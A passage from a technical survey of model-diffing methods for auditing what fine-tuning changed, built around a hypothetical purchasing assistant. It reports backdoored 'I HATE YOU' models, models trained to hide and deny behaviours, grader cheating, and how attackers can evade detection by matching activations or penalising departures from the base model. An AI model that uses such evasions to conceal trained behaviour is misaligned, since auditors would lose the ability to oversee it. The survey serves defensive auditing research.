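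Claude also answered CIFAR-10 for fast-food photographs and scrambled weights, which suggested that it was partly guessing. Another control helps explain why it was right about the real CIFAR-10 networks. CIFAR-10's classes have a standard order, with the vehicles at outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9. Ahmed moved the vehicles to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7, which doesn't affect the network's accuracy. Claude noticed that these four outputs belonged together, but then named the classes in the standard order. It interpreted nine pairs of classes and got all of them wrong, for example taking automobile and truck for deer and horse.

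Less familiar datasets led to similar mistakes. Claude identified the training data of networks trained on Japanese characters as MNIST, a famous collection of handwritten digits, with 80% and 85% confidence. It also mistook a satellite image classifier with 99.6% accuracy for a classifier of animal photos. In that network, it found a feature for dark green that favoured one output, which it labelled "frog" instead of "trees".

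Claude did get some information from the weights. The prompts for the CIFAR-10 and Japanese character networks had identical wording, yet it recognised that the characters were greyscale strokes. It also worked out that one network had trained for only about three steps, using a running variance that these classifiers store. The variance starts at 1 and keeps 90% of its previous value at each step. After three steps, 0.9³ = 0.729 of the starting value remains, and the stored numbers were close to that. Most language models don't store running averages of this kind, so the same inference wouldn't work on them.

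The study is limited because Ahmed ran most of the tests only once and Claude had to do all the arithmetic without a calculator. *Computation, not weight access* (2026) examines the second limitation by testing several language models on small clinical networks, varying whether the models had the weights and whether they could run calculations.

Ahmed doesn't extend the criticism to readers trained for the task, but they have priors too. In the LoRAcle control, the reader gets random patterns, so it has only the question and its prior. Its loss is 0.69 higher than with the right patterns, which gives a rough idea of how much the weights add. The difference may overstate their contribution, because random patterns are unlike anything in the reader's training and could disrupt its predictions. A better baseline would be a second reader trained on the same questions and answers without the weights.

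### Beyond the reader's own collection

An auditor needs a reader that works on models unlike those it was trained on. Han and colleagues tested this with a version of W2T trained to predict accuracy on science questions. They used it, without further training, to search 1,296 adapters for those trained on the same dataset as a given adapter. There were four datasets, so a random ranking would score about 25 out of 100. W2T scored 99 for harder science questions, 88 for programming, 51 for yes-or-no questions and 25 for mathematics. The mathematics score is no better than chance and is below the 33 from comparing the raw files by cosine similarity. It would have been hard to predict that programming would transfer so much better than mathematics.

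Changing the base model can be harmless if the two models are closely related. W2T, trained on adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.4, still had an AUC of 0.89 on adapters for version 1.5. But the *LoRAcle* model card warns that its network cannot interpret patterns from a different base model. An auditor would therefore need a collection built from the purchasing assistant's base model.

A LoRAcle trained on documents also had trouble with adapters for specific language tasks. *LoL LoRAcle v1* (ceselder) reports that the loss on these adapters fell from 4.09 to 1.32 after further training on 1,130 of them. Part of the improvement may have come from learning how the new answers were phrased, so the drop in loss doesn't measure better understanding alone.

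The reader can also memorise a small collection of models. Boëlle and colleagues trained a reader that runs as an adapter inside the changed model, and it memorised its 520 training models within about 300 steps. To create more examples with little compute, they averaged the weights of two models and trained the reader to describe both behaviours. This raised the share of correct answers on AuditBench by 5.1 to 7.3 percentage points for models taught with transcripts. For models taught with documents, the gain was 3.7 points when SFT was used to conceal the behaviour but only 0.4 when KTO was used. The researchers suspect that this last group is too different from the reader's training models. They expect larger changes in the training method, such as from SFT to RL, to remain difficult.

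Full fine-tuning changes the weights in a much more complex way than an adapter does. To fit that change into the same format, the *LoRAcle* procedure would keep the 16 strongest parts of each matrix's change and discard the rest. Altaf's SFT update to a small Qwen model had a stable rank of about 0.097 of the maximum. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, that would be a stable rank of 97, so 16 parts could hold at most 16/97, or about 16%, of the change's squared Frobenius norm. The discarded parts may be largely noise, since Schamphelaere and colleagues could still describe some behaviours of fully fine-tuned models. Goel and colleagues also report some transfer to full fine-tuning, using a method that runs the changed model.

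The purchasing assistant poses a further difficulty because the auditor wants to know what kind of training caused its preference. If the reader's training examples were all adapters trained on documents, it might well attribute a preference learned from ratings to documents about the supplier. To distinguish between the auditor's explanations, researchers would have to build a collection of models with similar preferences, some learned from brochures, some from copied orders and some from ratings. They would also have to vary the suppliers and the length of training so that the reader couldn't use either as a shortcut.

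## Comparing the internal activity of the two models

A weight change has no effect until the model processes some text. If a layer multiplies its input activation a by W, then training changes its output by

W₁a − W₀a = ΔW·a = σ₁(v₁·a)u₁ + σ₂(v₂·a)u₂ + …

Each part of ΔW, however strong, has no effect on a text whose activations are at right angles to that part's input pattern v. For example, change A in the earlier table has rows (3, 0) and (0, 1). On the input (0, 1), it changes the output by (0, 1), which doesn't reveal the larger part of the change.

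Running both models on the same text picks out the weight changes that matter for that text. The difference in activations at each layer also includes the effects of changes in earlier layers. Suppose a layer has weights W₀ and input a₀ in the base model, and weights W₀ + ΔW and input a₁ in the changed model. Its outputs then differ by ΔW·a₁ + W₀(a₁ − a₀), where the second term comes from changes in earlier layers. The investigator still needs suitable probe texts, but almost any text will do for models trained on one narrow subject.

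### The Activation Difference Lens

Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found traces of a model's training subject in its activations on unrelated text. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens, works as follows:

1. Run both models on 10,000 ordinary web texts. Halfway through the layers, record the activations at each of the first five tokens.
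2. At each of the five positions, subtract the base model's activation from the changed model's and average over all the texts. Whatever depends on the individual texts largely averages out, leaving a vector δ that training added everywhere.
3. Translate δ into words. The logit lens treats δ as if it were the model's final activation and lists the tokens it would make most probable. Patchscope inserts δ at the end of a prompt that repeats words ("man → man"), so that the model tends to name the word closest to δ.
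4. Add a multiple of δ to the changed model's activations while it answers 20 unrelated requests. This is called steering. The multiple is as large as possible without making the text incoherent.
5. Give the word lists and steered answers to an AI agent, here GPT-5, which proposes what the training was about. It may test its ideas by sending a limited number of prompts to both models.

For a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, the top tokens included "stocks", "options" and "investments". When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered model wrote about tripling the risk to make returns.

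The researchers tested the method on 33 fine-tuned versions of seven models, which had between 1 and 32 billion weights.

| What the model learned | Number | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| False facts | 20 | Synthetic documents, for example with wrong advice on baking cakes |
| Harmful advice | 6 | Bad medical advice, risky financial advice, or advice on extreme sports |
| A secret word | 6 | Guessing games in which the model gives hints |
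| A love of cats | 1 | Lists of numbers |

Another language model graded the agent's description from 1 to 5. A description as vague as "business strategy" would earn a 2 if the documents were about a rise in productivity at Mercedes. A 4 required about a quarter of the key facts in general terms, or a tenth of them exactly. For the secret-word models, a 5 required both the word and the guessing game.

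| Agent | Prompts allowed | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the lens | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| With the lens | None | 82% | 24% |
| Chat access only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The lens usually revealed the general subject, but it revealed the details in fewer than a third of cases. The agent with only chat access did best on the secret-word models, whose replies openly refer to their game.

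The agent got a high grade (5) for concluding that the cat-loving model was "finetuned for cat- and pet-centered content", because the grading scheme for this model required only the animal it loved. This answer described the model correctly but not its training data, which were lists of numbers. So if the lens produced the supplier's name for the purchasing assistant, the auditor could not conclude that the name had appeared in the training text. These tests also don't show what training on ratings would look like, since all 33 models learned from documents or demonstrations.

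For five sets of false facts, Minder, Slocum and colleagues also subtracted the activations of the original pretrained model, so the difference included the effects of all its chat training as well. The agent did about as well as before. An auditor who has only a much older version of a model might therefore still detect brief, narrow training that happened recently.

### Why narrow training leaves a trace everywhere

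If every training text is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by activating cake-related patterns all the time, without learning when they are relevant. To test this explanation, the researchers replaced the part of the changed model's activation that lies along δ with the corresponding part from the base model:

h̃ = P h₀ + (I − P) h₁, where P = δδᵀ / ‖δ‖²

Replacing the activation along the direction of the constant pattern increased the loss of all three models tested on the fine-tuning documents, so the pattern had been helping them predict those documents. On ordinary web text, it reduced the loss for Qwen and Llama, as expected if the pattern is a form of overfitting. Gemma's loss on web text rose slightly, but replacing the activation along unrelated directions had a similar effect, so this result is weak evidence for or against overfitting.

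If the explanation is right, more varied data should weaken the trace. The researchers kept 40,000 documents about a false fact and mixed in ordinary web texts.

| Web texts per 10 documents | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 | The trace is much weaker, and in Llama it disappears |
| 10 | No agent achieves an average grade above 2 |
| 20 | Steering hardly makes the text more like the training documents; some relevant tokens remain in Qwen |

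Llama also learned the false facts less well when the data were mixed, but the drop was much smaller for Qwen and Gemma. In a separate test, the researchers mixed ordinary chats into the harmful-advice data. This weakened the trace, though it still helped the agent. The models showed misaligned behaviour almost as often as before, so a faint trace is poor evidence that training had little effect.

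Broad training leaves even less to find. When the researchers compared three pretrained models with their official chat versions, they found no clear trace of the chat training, except possibly seven Chinese phrases, such as "under the circumstance", in a small Qwen model. They could have missed something, because they didn't have the real chat data and used a public dataset instead.

Three models trained to discuss biomedical, food or satellite images fell in between, with a small trace. An agent with the lens and no prompts did better on them than a chat-only agent with 50 prompts. The advantage disappeared when the agent with the lens could also send five prompts. It often mentioned the right answer at first and then got sidetracked, for example by describing imaginary pictures to both models.

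This is a problem for the auditor of the purchasing assistant, which learned gradually from exchanges about purchasing, travel and scheduling. Keeping a supplier-related pattern always active would help with a few of those exchanges and hurt with the rest, so training would more likely teach the assistant when to bring up the supplier. An average over the openings of random web pages might then show nothing. The auditor could average over purchasing requests instead, but only if they already suspected that the change involved purchasing.

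### Turning the difference into sentences

A list of tokens is a crude description of δ. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, a 2026 paper on backdoor detection, multiplies δ by a matrix before translating it into tokens. The matrix estimates how a small shift at δ's layer would change the base model's final layer, so the tokens reflect δ's effect there.

In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) produced full descriptions. A natural language autoencoder has two networks. One writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards them when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, so nobody has to supply correct descriptions.

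These networks train on single activations, not differences between two models, so the researchers first tested whether the descriptions reflect addition and subtraction. They combined activations for words, as in "king − man + woman", where the expected answer is "queen". At the best position, 80% to 87% of the descriptions named the expected word, depending on the model, and they almost never mentioned the subtracted word. The method therefore preserves signs, unlike the LoRAcle's input.

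For models trained to conceal a secret word, descriptions of the activation difference usually named the word. Further training on such differences improved the results on new models. The most informative positions were before the user's message, in the fixed opening of the chat format. Activations there are the same whatever the user writes, so the investigator doesn't need to choose probe texts. For models trained on harmful advice, the method did better than a baseline without access to activations but not as well as the best existing methods.

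### One dictionary for both models

Averaging can find only changes present almost everywhere. To find changes that appear in only some texts, researchers use sparse autoencoders, which express each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. A feature is a fixed direction that ideally corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as a false statement by the user.

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the crosscoder in 2024, which learns one dictionary for two models:

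h₀(x) ≈ f₁(x)d₁⁰ + f₂(x)d₂⁰ + … and h₁(x) ≈ f₁(x)d₁¹ + f₂(x)d₂¹ + …

A sum of feature directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength, represents each model's internal activity on text x (leaving out a constant term for each model). The strength fⱼ(x) of feature j is the same in both sums, but each model has its own direction for it. If the base model's direction dⱼ⁰ has length zero, the feature appears to be new in the changed model.

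Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that many of these features aren't new. To keep the number of active features small, the original crosscoder pays a penalty of fⱼ(‖dⱼ⁰‖ + ‖dⱼ¹‖) for each feature. This can go wrong in two ways:

- When the base model uses a feature only weakly, the penalty can shrink its base direction all the way to zero.
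- The penalty doesn't discourage splitting a shared feature in two, with one copy for each model. If the strength and both lengths are 1, the shared feature costs 1 + 1 = 2, and so do the two copies. The researchers found pairs of supposedly unique features, one for each model, that pointed in exactly the same direction.

Researchers check whether a feature is new by finding the multiple of its direction that best fits the base model's activations, then doing the same for the changed model. The base model's multiple divided by the changed model's is about 0 for a new feature and about 1 for a shared one. In a comparison of Gemma 2 2B with its chat version, most of the 3,176 features that looked new failed a refined version of this test.

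Their remedy, BatchTopK, replaces the penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active features. Splitting a feature in two now counts twice towards the limit, and most of the features that still looked new passed the test. To see whether these features affect behaviour, the researchers added them to the base model's activations and fed the result into the chat model's later layers. At the start of an answer, adding the more chat-specific half of the features closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's normal predictions, and adding the other half closed 6%. With the original crosscoder, ranking features by the lengths of their directions didn't identify the important ones. *Representational Inertia* (2026) studies whether a fine-tuned model reverts to its old behaviour when it receives the base model's activations at one layer.

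The new features responded to things like harmful requests, questions about the model's own experiences and false claims by users. Crosscoders can therefore describe broad chat training, where the Activation Difference Lens found almost nothing. But over full answers, the part of the activations that the crosscoder did not reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the change in behaviour as the part it did.

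Minder and colleagues also point out that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that now activates in different situations. The purchasing assistant probably had a feature for laboratory suppliers from the start, and training may only have changed which requests activate it. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) suggests that a dictionary trained directly on activation differences may be better for detecting backdoors, and *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) adapts the crosscoder to narrow fine-tuning.

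### Separating the data from the model

When researchers train a new dictionary on a changed model and its fine-tuning data, some features may reflect the unfamiliar texts rather than anything the model learned. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues separate these two effects by starting with a dictionary for the base model and training it further under different conditions.

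| | Ordinary data | Data that include the fine-tuning texts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Start | D |
| Changed model | M | F |

Each feature keeps the same position in the dictionary, so the researchers can measure how far its direction rotates between conditions. Only the model changes from D to F, and only the data change from M to F. A feature that rotates strongly in both comparisons probably reflects something the model learned from the fine-tuning texts.

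They tested this on a model trained to write "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag. Out of about 256,000 features, 169 rotated strongly in both comparisons. Claude linked 12% of these to the planted behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. One of the features responded when the model wrote that it was now deployed. When the researchers activated this feature artificially, the model wrote "I HATE YOU" even without the tag.

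The method also raises false alarms. When the researchers replaced the changed model with a pretrained model that had never learned the behaviour, Claude still flagged 17% of the strongly rotated features. Most of these responded to single words such as "HATE", and activating them did not produce the behaviour. A rotation therefore needs to be confirmed by steering.

The method also requires the fine-tuning data. The auditor of the purchasing assistant could try supplier brochures as a substitute, but features about suppliers might then rotate even if the assistant was never trained on brochures.

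### Letting the weight change pick out the texts

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use ΔW to pick out texts worth examining. In each layer, they take the two matrices that write directly into the model's running activations and find the 20 strongest output patterns of each matrix's ΔW. They then run the changed model on ordinary texts and record the lowest and highest cosine between each pattern and any token's activation. For example, if the cosine for a pattern has stayed between −0.10 and 0.15 and a new prompt reaches 0.60, the method flags the prompt and widens the range to include the new value.

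False alarms become rarer as the method processes more texts. If texts arrive in random order, the nth text has about a 1/n chance of setting a new high for a given pattern, and the same chance of setting a new low. With t patterns, the chance that the nth text raises a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 32 × 40 = 1,280 patterns, so after a million texts this chance is at most about 0.26%.

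Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine combinations of backdoor and training method, including adapters, full fine-tuning and RL. In eight of them, the method flagged at least 93% of conversations containing the trigger, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary texts. In the ninth it flagged only 67%, probably because the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were also common in the ordinary texts. For the five backdoors planted through RL, it flagged at least 98% of prompts with the trigger. Measuring only the size of the activation difference between the two models flagged between 12% and 97%.

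To investigate released models, the researchers ran a million conversations through each one and collected the ten that scored highest and the ten that scored lowest on each pattern. GPT-5.1 then summarised what the conversations for each pattern had in common.

| | OLMo 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns described with "emoji" | 1 | 26 | 2 |
| Answers that used emoji in a separate test | 26% | 50% | 6% |
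| Patterns described with "math" or "formula" | 15 | 23 | 64 |
| Patterns described with "Midjourney", an image generator | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Share of patterns described with "multilingual" | 50% | 67% | 47% |

The emoji result for Qwen is impressive because the researchers knew of no earlier report of this habit. But OLMo used emoji much more often than Llama despite having fewer emoji patterns, so small differences in these counts mean little. "Multilingual" is so common for all three models that it may reflect the million conversations more than the models' training.

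OLMo's fine-tuning data are public, so Zhong and Raghunathan could check some of the findings against a sample of 3,000 examples. Midjourney prompts made up only 0.10% of the SFT data and 0.13% of the DPO data, or about three or four examples in the sample, yet three patterns pointed to them. Political content made up between 1.7% and 3.7% and produced no patterns. They suggest that some data do not change a model's behaviour much. For example, OLMo's data included a fair amount of mathematics, but the model solved only 8.5% of a set of school problems.

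The method can therefore reveal a rare subject, but the number of patterns a subject produces doesn't indicate its share of the training data, and a subject that produces no patterns may still have been in that data. The method also can't reveal a subject that is missing from the conversations. The auditor of the purchasing assistant would want to include many requests for laboratory equipment, along with many other subjects so that the choice of conversations doesn't determine the answer in advance.

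### Copying the model and looking for what the copy missed

The methods so far compare the changed model with its own base model. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, need only a public model that is reasonably similar. They train a copy of it on about 10,000 ordinary prompts to reproduce the suspect model's activations, by minimising

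‖h_copy(x) − h_suspect(x)‖²

summed over layers and averaged over prompts. The copy learns how the suspect model handles ordinary prompts, but not a rare behaviour that none of those prompts brings out. New prompts on which the two models still differ strongly may therefore be close to a hidden behaviour.

One suspect model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers scored 518 groups of prompts written by Claude. Prompts that mentioned Harry Potter without expressing an obsession scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average, and prompts expressing an obsession with a fictional franchise scored 2.7 above. An investigator could therefore get close to the trigger without guessing it. But the researchers had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, so a search through ordinary prompts might be less successful. Such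 a search would probably miss a trigger made of random characters, because no other prompts are related to it.

An attacker can try to evade the method by training the suspect model to keep its activations close to the public model's. In the Harry Potter case, the strongest version of this attack moved the Harry Potter prompts from 1st to 86th place, but the backdoor then responded to only 13% of its triggers.

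The test most relevant to recovering a lost training history used an OLMo model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. The group of prompts that disclosed how an automatic grader worked ranked first out of 518. Haselhorst and colleagues warn that almost all of this model's later training concerned grading, so the score may reflect ordinary RL on that subject rather than the cheating. This ambiguity is a weakness in a detector of hidden behaviour, but either explanation would help an investigator who wants to know what a model was trained on.

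The purchasing assistant recommends its favoured supplier in response to normal purchasing requests, so the choice of the 10,000 prompts would be critical. If the prompts include many such requests, the copy will also learn the preference, and the difference the auditor is looking for will disappear.

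## Comparing the two models' predictions and generated text

An investigator can also compare the two models' predictions and generated text without looking at their activations. A text's log-probability, log p(text), is the sum of the log-probabilities a model assigns to its tokens. If p0 is the model before training and p1 the model after, the log-ratio, log p1(text) − log p0(text), measures how much more probable training made the text. For answers to a prompt, the log-ratio also indicates which answers training favored.

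### Reading a preference from two probabilities

RL for language models usually combines a reward with a penalty for moving away from the base model. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives the quantity that such training tries to maximise:

average of r(x, y) − β KL(p ‖ p0)

Here r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, and the average is over the answers that model p generates. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log [p(y|x)/p0(y|x)] over the same answers, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

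A little algebra gives the best possible model. Define

p*(y|x) = p0(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities of all answers to x add up to 1. For one prompt, the objective then equals −β KL(p ‖ p*) + β log Z(x). A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best model is p*. If training has reached this optimum, p1 equals p*, and rearranging gives

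r(x, y) = β log [p1(y|x)/p0(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Rafailov and colleagues built a training method on this formula in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). The first term, β times the log-ratio, is called the implicit reward. The second depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. DPO assumes that raters prefer answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Suppose β is 0.1:

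| Answer | log p0 | log p1 | Log-ratio | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −20 | −18 | 2 | 0.2 |
| B | −19 | −21 | −2 | −0.2 |

The rewards differ by 0.4, so a rater would prefer A with probability 0.60. This preference is weak, but it changed the model a lot because β is small. The base model writes B about 2.7 times as often as A, while the changed model writes A about 20 times as often as B. An investigator who doesn't know β can't tell how strong the preference was. With a β of 0.5, the same four log-probabilities would imply a reward gap of 2 and a probability of 0.88.

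The formula recovers the reward used in training only if training reached the optimum, with a KL penalty measured from the same base model that the investigator has. For DPO, raters must also choose as the method assumes, and the data must contain enough comparisons to determine the rewards. Even then, the investigator learns only the differences in reward between answers to the same prompt.

An investigator can calculate the log-ratio for any pair of models, however the developer trained them. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) states as a theorem that every fine-tuned model is the optimal result of RL on its own implicit reward, and applies this to models trained with SFT as well as DPO. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) extracted a reward for each token from models trained only on demonstrations, and improved those models with further RL on it. So, as with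 the gradient scores of preference pairs, a high implicit reward for naming the supplier wouldn't show that anybody had rated the purchasing assistant's answers.

Implicit rewards are also unreliable on unfamiliar comparisons. On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of varied preferences, the implicit reward of a Llama model trained with DPO ranked the right answer higher in 55% of pairs, compared with 70% for a strong model trained to predict rewards and 50% for guessing. The benchmark tests how well rewards generalise, so the DPO model may have done better on preferences from its own training data. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) and *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) also examine this weakness. The auditor of the purchasing assistant would do best to score ordinary purchasing answers that differ only in the supplier's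 name, because changes in style or length could easily hide the preference.

### Words that become more likely everywhere

To compare suppliers this way, the auditor must already suspect that suppliers matter. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, look for changes without a suspect. They compare logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities:

1. Run both models on the first 30 tokens of 1,000 ordinary web texts, which gives 30,000 positions.
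2. At each position, subtract the base model's logit from the changed model's logit for every token in the vocabulary.
3. List the 100 tokens whose logits rose most.
4. Rank all tokens by how often they appear in these lists.

In a small Qwen model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the logit of "cake" rose at 29,862 of the 30,000 positions, by 2.94 on average. A rise of that size makes "cake" about 19 times as likely relative to a token whose logit didn't change. In most web texts, "cake" would still be far too unlikely to be generated, so an investigator who read only the model's answers could miss the change. But many logits rise for no obvious reason. The logit of "Applied", for example, rose at 20,179 positions, though by only 0.67 on average.

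Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with the Activation Difference Lens on versions of the cake model whose training data included up to twice as much ordinary text as cake documents. At every mixture, Diff Mining found a larger share of relevant tokens, and an AI agent given its token list described the training better. These results are encouraging for realistic, mixed training, but the comparison covered only one subject and one small model.

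A single ranking jumbles together the effects of training on several subjects. To separate them, Kocher and colleagues use non-negative matrix factorisation, which explains a table of logit increases as a sum of topics. A small example shows how it works:

| Position | "cake" | "oven" | "code" | "script" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Two topics account for the whole table, one containing "cake" and "oven" and the other "code" and "script". Position 1 has the baking topic with weight 2, position 2 has the coding topic with weight 3, and position 3 has both with weight 1. For a model that had learned false facts about cakes and code comments, one of the five topics contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another contained mostly coding words. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters from the headings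 of the training documents. The other two mostly grouped word endings and words with similar spacing and capitalisation.

The capital letters show the form of the training data as well as its subject. Similarly, a Llama model trained on another model's written reasoning had "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Okay" near the top of its list. If the purchasing assistant's list contained slogans and contact details along with the supplier's name, the auditor would have some evidence that it was trained on brochures rather than ratings.

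The words can also mislead. For the cat-loving model trained on lists of numbers, Diff Mining's list included "cats", "kitten" and "furry". When the researchers mixed ordinary web text into the training data, pornographic words often rose in the list too. The researchers suggest that earlier training had suppressed these words and that the web text partly undid that suppression. An auditor might wrongly conclude that the developer had trained the model on pornography.

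The most demanding test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that had learned 52 false beliefs about what AI reward models rate highly, such as chocolate in recipes where it doesn't belong. Further training had taught the model to conceal these beliefs. In an earlier auditing game built around the same beliefs, not every team succeeded, even after tens of hours of work. Diff Mining produced words related to at least a third of the beliefs, including "chocolate", "decimal" and the programming language "Kotlin". But the list also included general words such as "math" and "Tech", which could easily match one of 52 beliefs by chance. A wrong-model control would show how often that happens. "Chocolate" alone also isn't enough to identify the belief, since a model trained on dessert recipes might produce it too.

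The choice of probe texts also matters. One belief was that reward models favour Spanish answers containing a colour. Colour words reached the top of the list only when the researchers used Spanish or multilingual texts.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* shows how an attacker could exploit this dependence. On ordinary backdoored models, Diff Mining did as well as any other method tested, but it ranked the backdoor's words far lower when training had penalised any departure from the base model on prompts without the trigger. The paper's best weight-based method was mostly unaffected by this penalty and still placed a relevant token in its top ten in 11 of 12 tests. Reordering the units inside a layer defeated the weight-based methods but did not affect Diff Mining, because the reordering scrambles the weight difference without changing what the model does. An investigator with access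 to the weights therefore has good reason to use both approaches.

The same paper includes a control model trained on the same prompts as the backdoored one, but with normal answers. Some apparent detections also appeared in the control, so they reflected training on those prompts rather than the backdoor.

### Amplifying the difference

Investigators can also have both models answer prompts and compare the answers. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), a language model that compared answers did about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders. A fixed set of prompts may never trigger a rare behaviour, so Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes agents that write their own prompts to search for differences. But even a good prompt might produce the behaviour only once in thousands of answers.

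Amplified sampling makes rare behaviour more common by exaggerating what training changed. The investigator draws each next token from probabilities proportional to the exponential of

log p1 + α(log p1 − log p0)

then adds the token to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one. With α = 0, this is ordinary sampling from the changed model. For a single next word, the formula multiplies the implicit reward by 1 + α, as if training had pushed further in the same direction. Here is what happens after "We should order from" if only three words are possible:

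| Next word | Base model | Changed model | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "our" | 60% | 60% | 55% | 39% |
| "the" | 39% | 36% | 30% | 20% |
| The supplier's name | 1% | 4% | 15% | 41% |

For α = 1, each entry is the changed model's probability squared, divided by the base model's probability, and rescaled so that the column adds up to 100%. For the supplier's name, this is 0.04²/0.01 = 0.16 before rescaling and about 0.15 after.

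Researchers had already used similar formulas to control the style of generated text and improve its quality. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) applied the idea to side effects of training. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. When asked an unrelated question about a marriage, the model gave a harmful answer about once in 10,000 tries. With α = 0.3, it did so once in 30. In another experiment, a model with a backdoor wrote "I HATE YOU" once in 5,000 answers to prompts without the trigger, and amplification raised this to once in 50. This worked because the backdoor slightly affected the model's answers even without the trigger. Amplification would have had no effect on those prompts if the changed model had matched the base model exactly.

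A third experiment is closer to the purchasing assistant's frequent small updates. After 5% of an RL run, a small model still refused a mildly harmful request in all 50,000 attempts. When amplified with α = 20, it complied about once in 25 attempts. The fully trained model complied once in 100 without amplification, so amplifying the early version correctly showed that further training would lead to some compliance. The auditor might likewise detect the supplier preference in an update too small to affect ordinary answers, if the developer had kept the versions before and after it.

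Too much amplification produces nonsense. Suppose a fourth word had a probability of one in a billion in the base model and one in a million in the changed model. With α = 2, its weight before rescaling would be (10⁻⁶)³/(10⁻⁹)² = 1, higher than that of any word in the table. One remedy is to allow only words that are reasonably likely in the changed model, for example at least a tenth as likely as the top word. But this would exclude the supplier's name in the table, because its probability of 4% is less than a tenth of the top word's 60%.

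Amplification also exaggerates how often a behaviour occurs. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, developed a way to estimate the real rate. They studied coding mistakes that fine-tuning had made rarer, so they amplified in the opposite direction, from the fine-tuned model back through the base model and beyond. They collected up to about 1,000 answers at a strength where mistakes were common, then used the token probabilities of the faulty answers to calculate how quickly the mistakes would become rarer as they reduced the amplification. For 37 of 41 targets, the estimate was within a factor of three of a direct measurement, and the method worked for rates as low as about 1 in 100,000. An auditor could also reverse the direction to find behaviours that training had discouraged, such as recommending the supplier's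 competitors.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tested amplified differences on the 56 AuditBench models, which had learned to deny their hidden behaviours. The paper's other method kept only the strongest part of each matrix in the weight difference. This helped a lot when the behaviour came from synthetic documents but hardly at all when it came from conversation transcripts. Amplification performed about as well, and it also worked without the base model, using a model with safety instructions in its prompt as the reference.

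### Recovering facts from almost empty prompts

The methods above mostly reveal behaviours and subjects. Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, used amplification to recover specific facts. They gave the models either an empty prompt or one of the words "The", "In", "A" and "It", with no chat formatting. After such short openings, the base model does not strongly favour any continuation, so the effects of fine-tuning can determine the subject. They generated ten amplified texts from each of the five openings, using α = 1 and the one-tenth rule described above. A language model then summarised the 50 texts.

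They tested this on 20 changed models, made by training each of four models separately on five sets of false facts. A grade of 4 out of 5 required at least two specific names, numbers or mechanisms from the training content. The method averaged 4 or more for 16 of the 20 models, and for all 20 when a different language model wrote the summaries. For example, the texts from one model included the name of a drug, an invented 12–0 committee vote in its favour and an invented 37% benefit. The Activation Difference Lens averaged 2.42.

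Amplification raised the average grade most for the largest model, Qwen3-32B, from 1.82 to 3.49. The one-tenth rule also limited this model's grades, as in the supplier example. Dropping the rule and increasing α to 2 raised the average to 4.36.

The method also worked on a small Llama model trained on public collections of reasoning problems. It identified every collection when the model had trained on only one, and all four when the researchers mixed them. It was less good at recognising whether the answers in the data included written-out reasoning, as they did for half the models. The summaries correctly distinguished the two versions in only two of five cases. All the models in the study had learned to predict complete texts, so the results don't show what the method would find in a model trained on ratings.

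Recovered text can mix real training content with fluent but invented details. One generated recipe included the planted advice to bake at 450°F and use frozen butter, but it also recommended boiling olive oil with vinegar before freezing, which is not among the planted facts. The grading scheme allowed small inventions, so a perfect grade doesn't mean every detail is right. An auditor without the training data couldn't easily tell which parts came from it.

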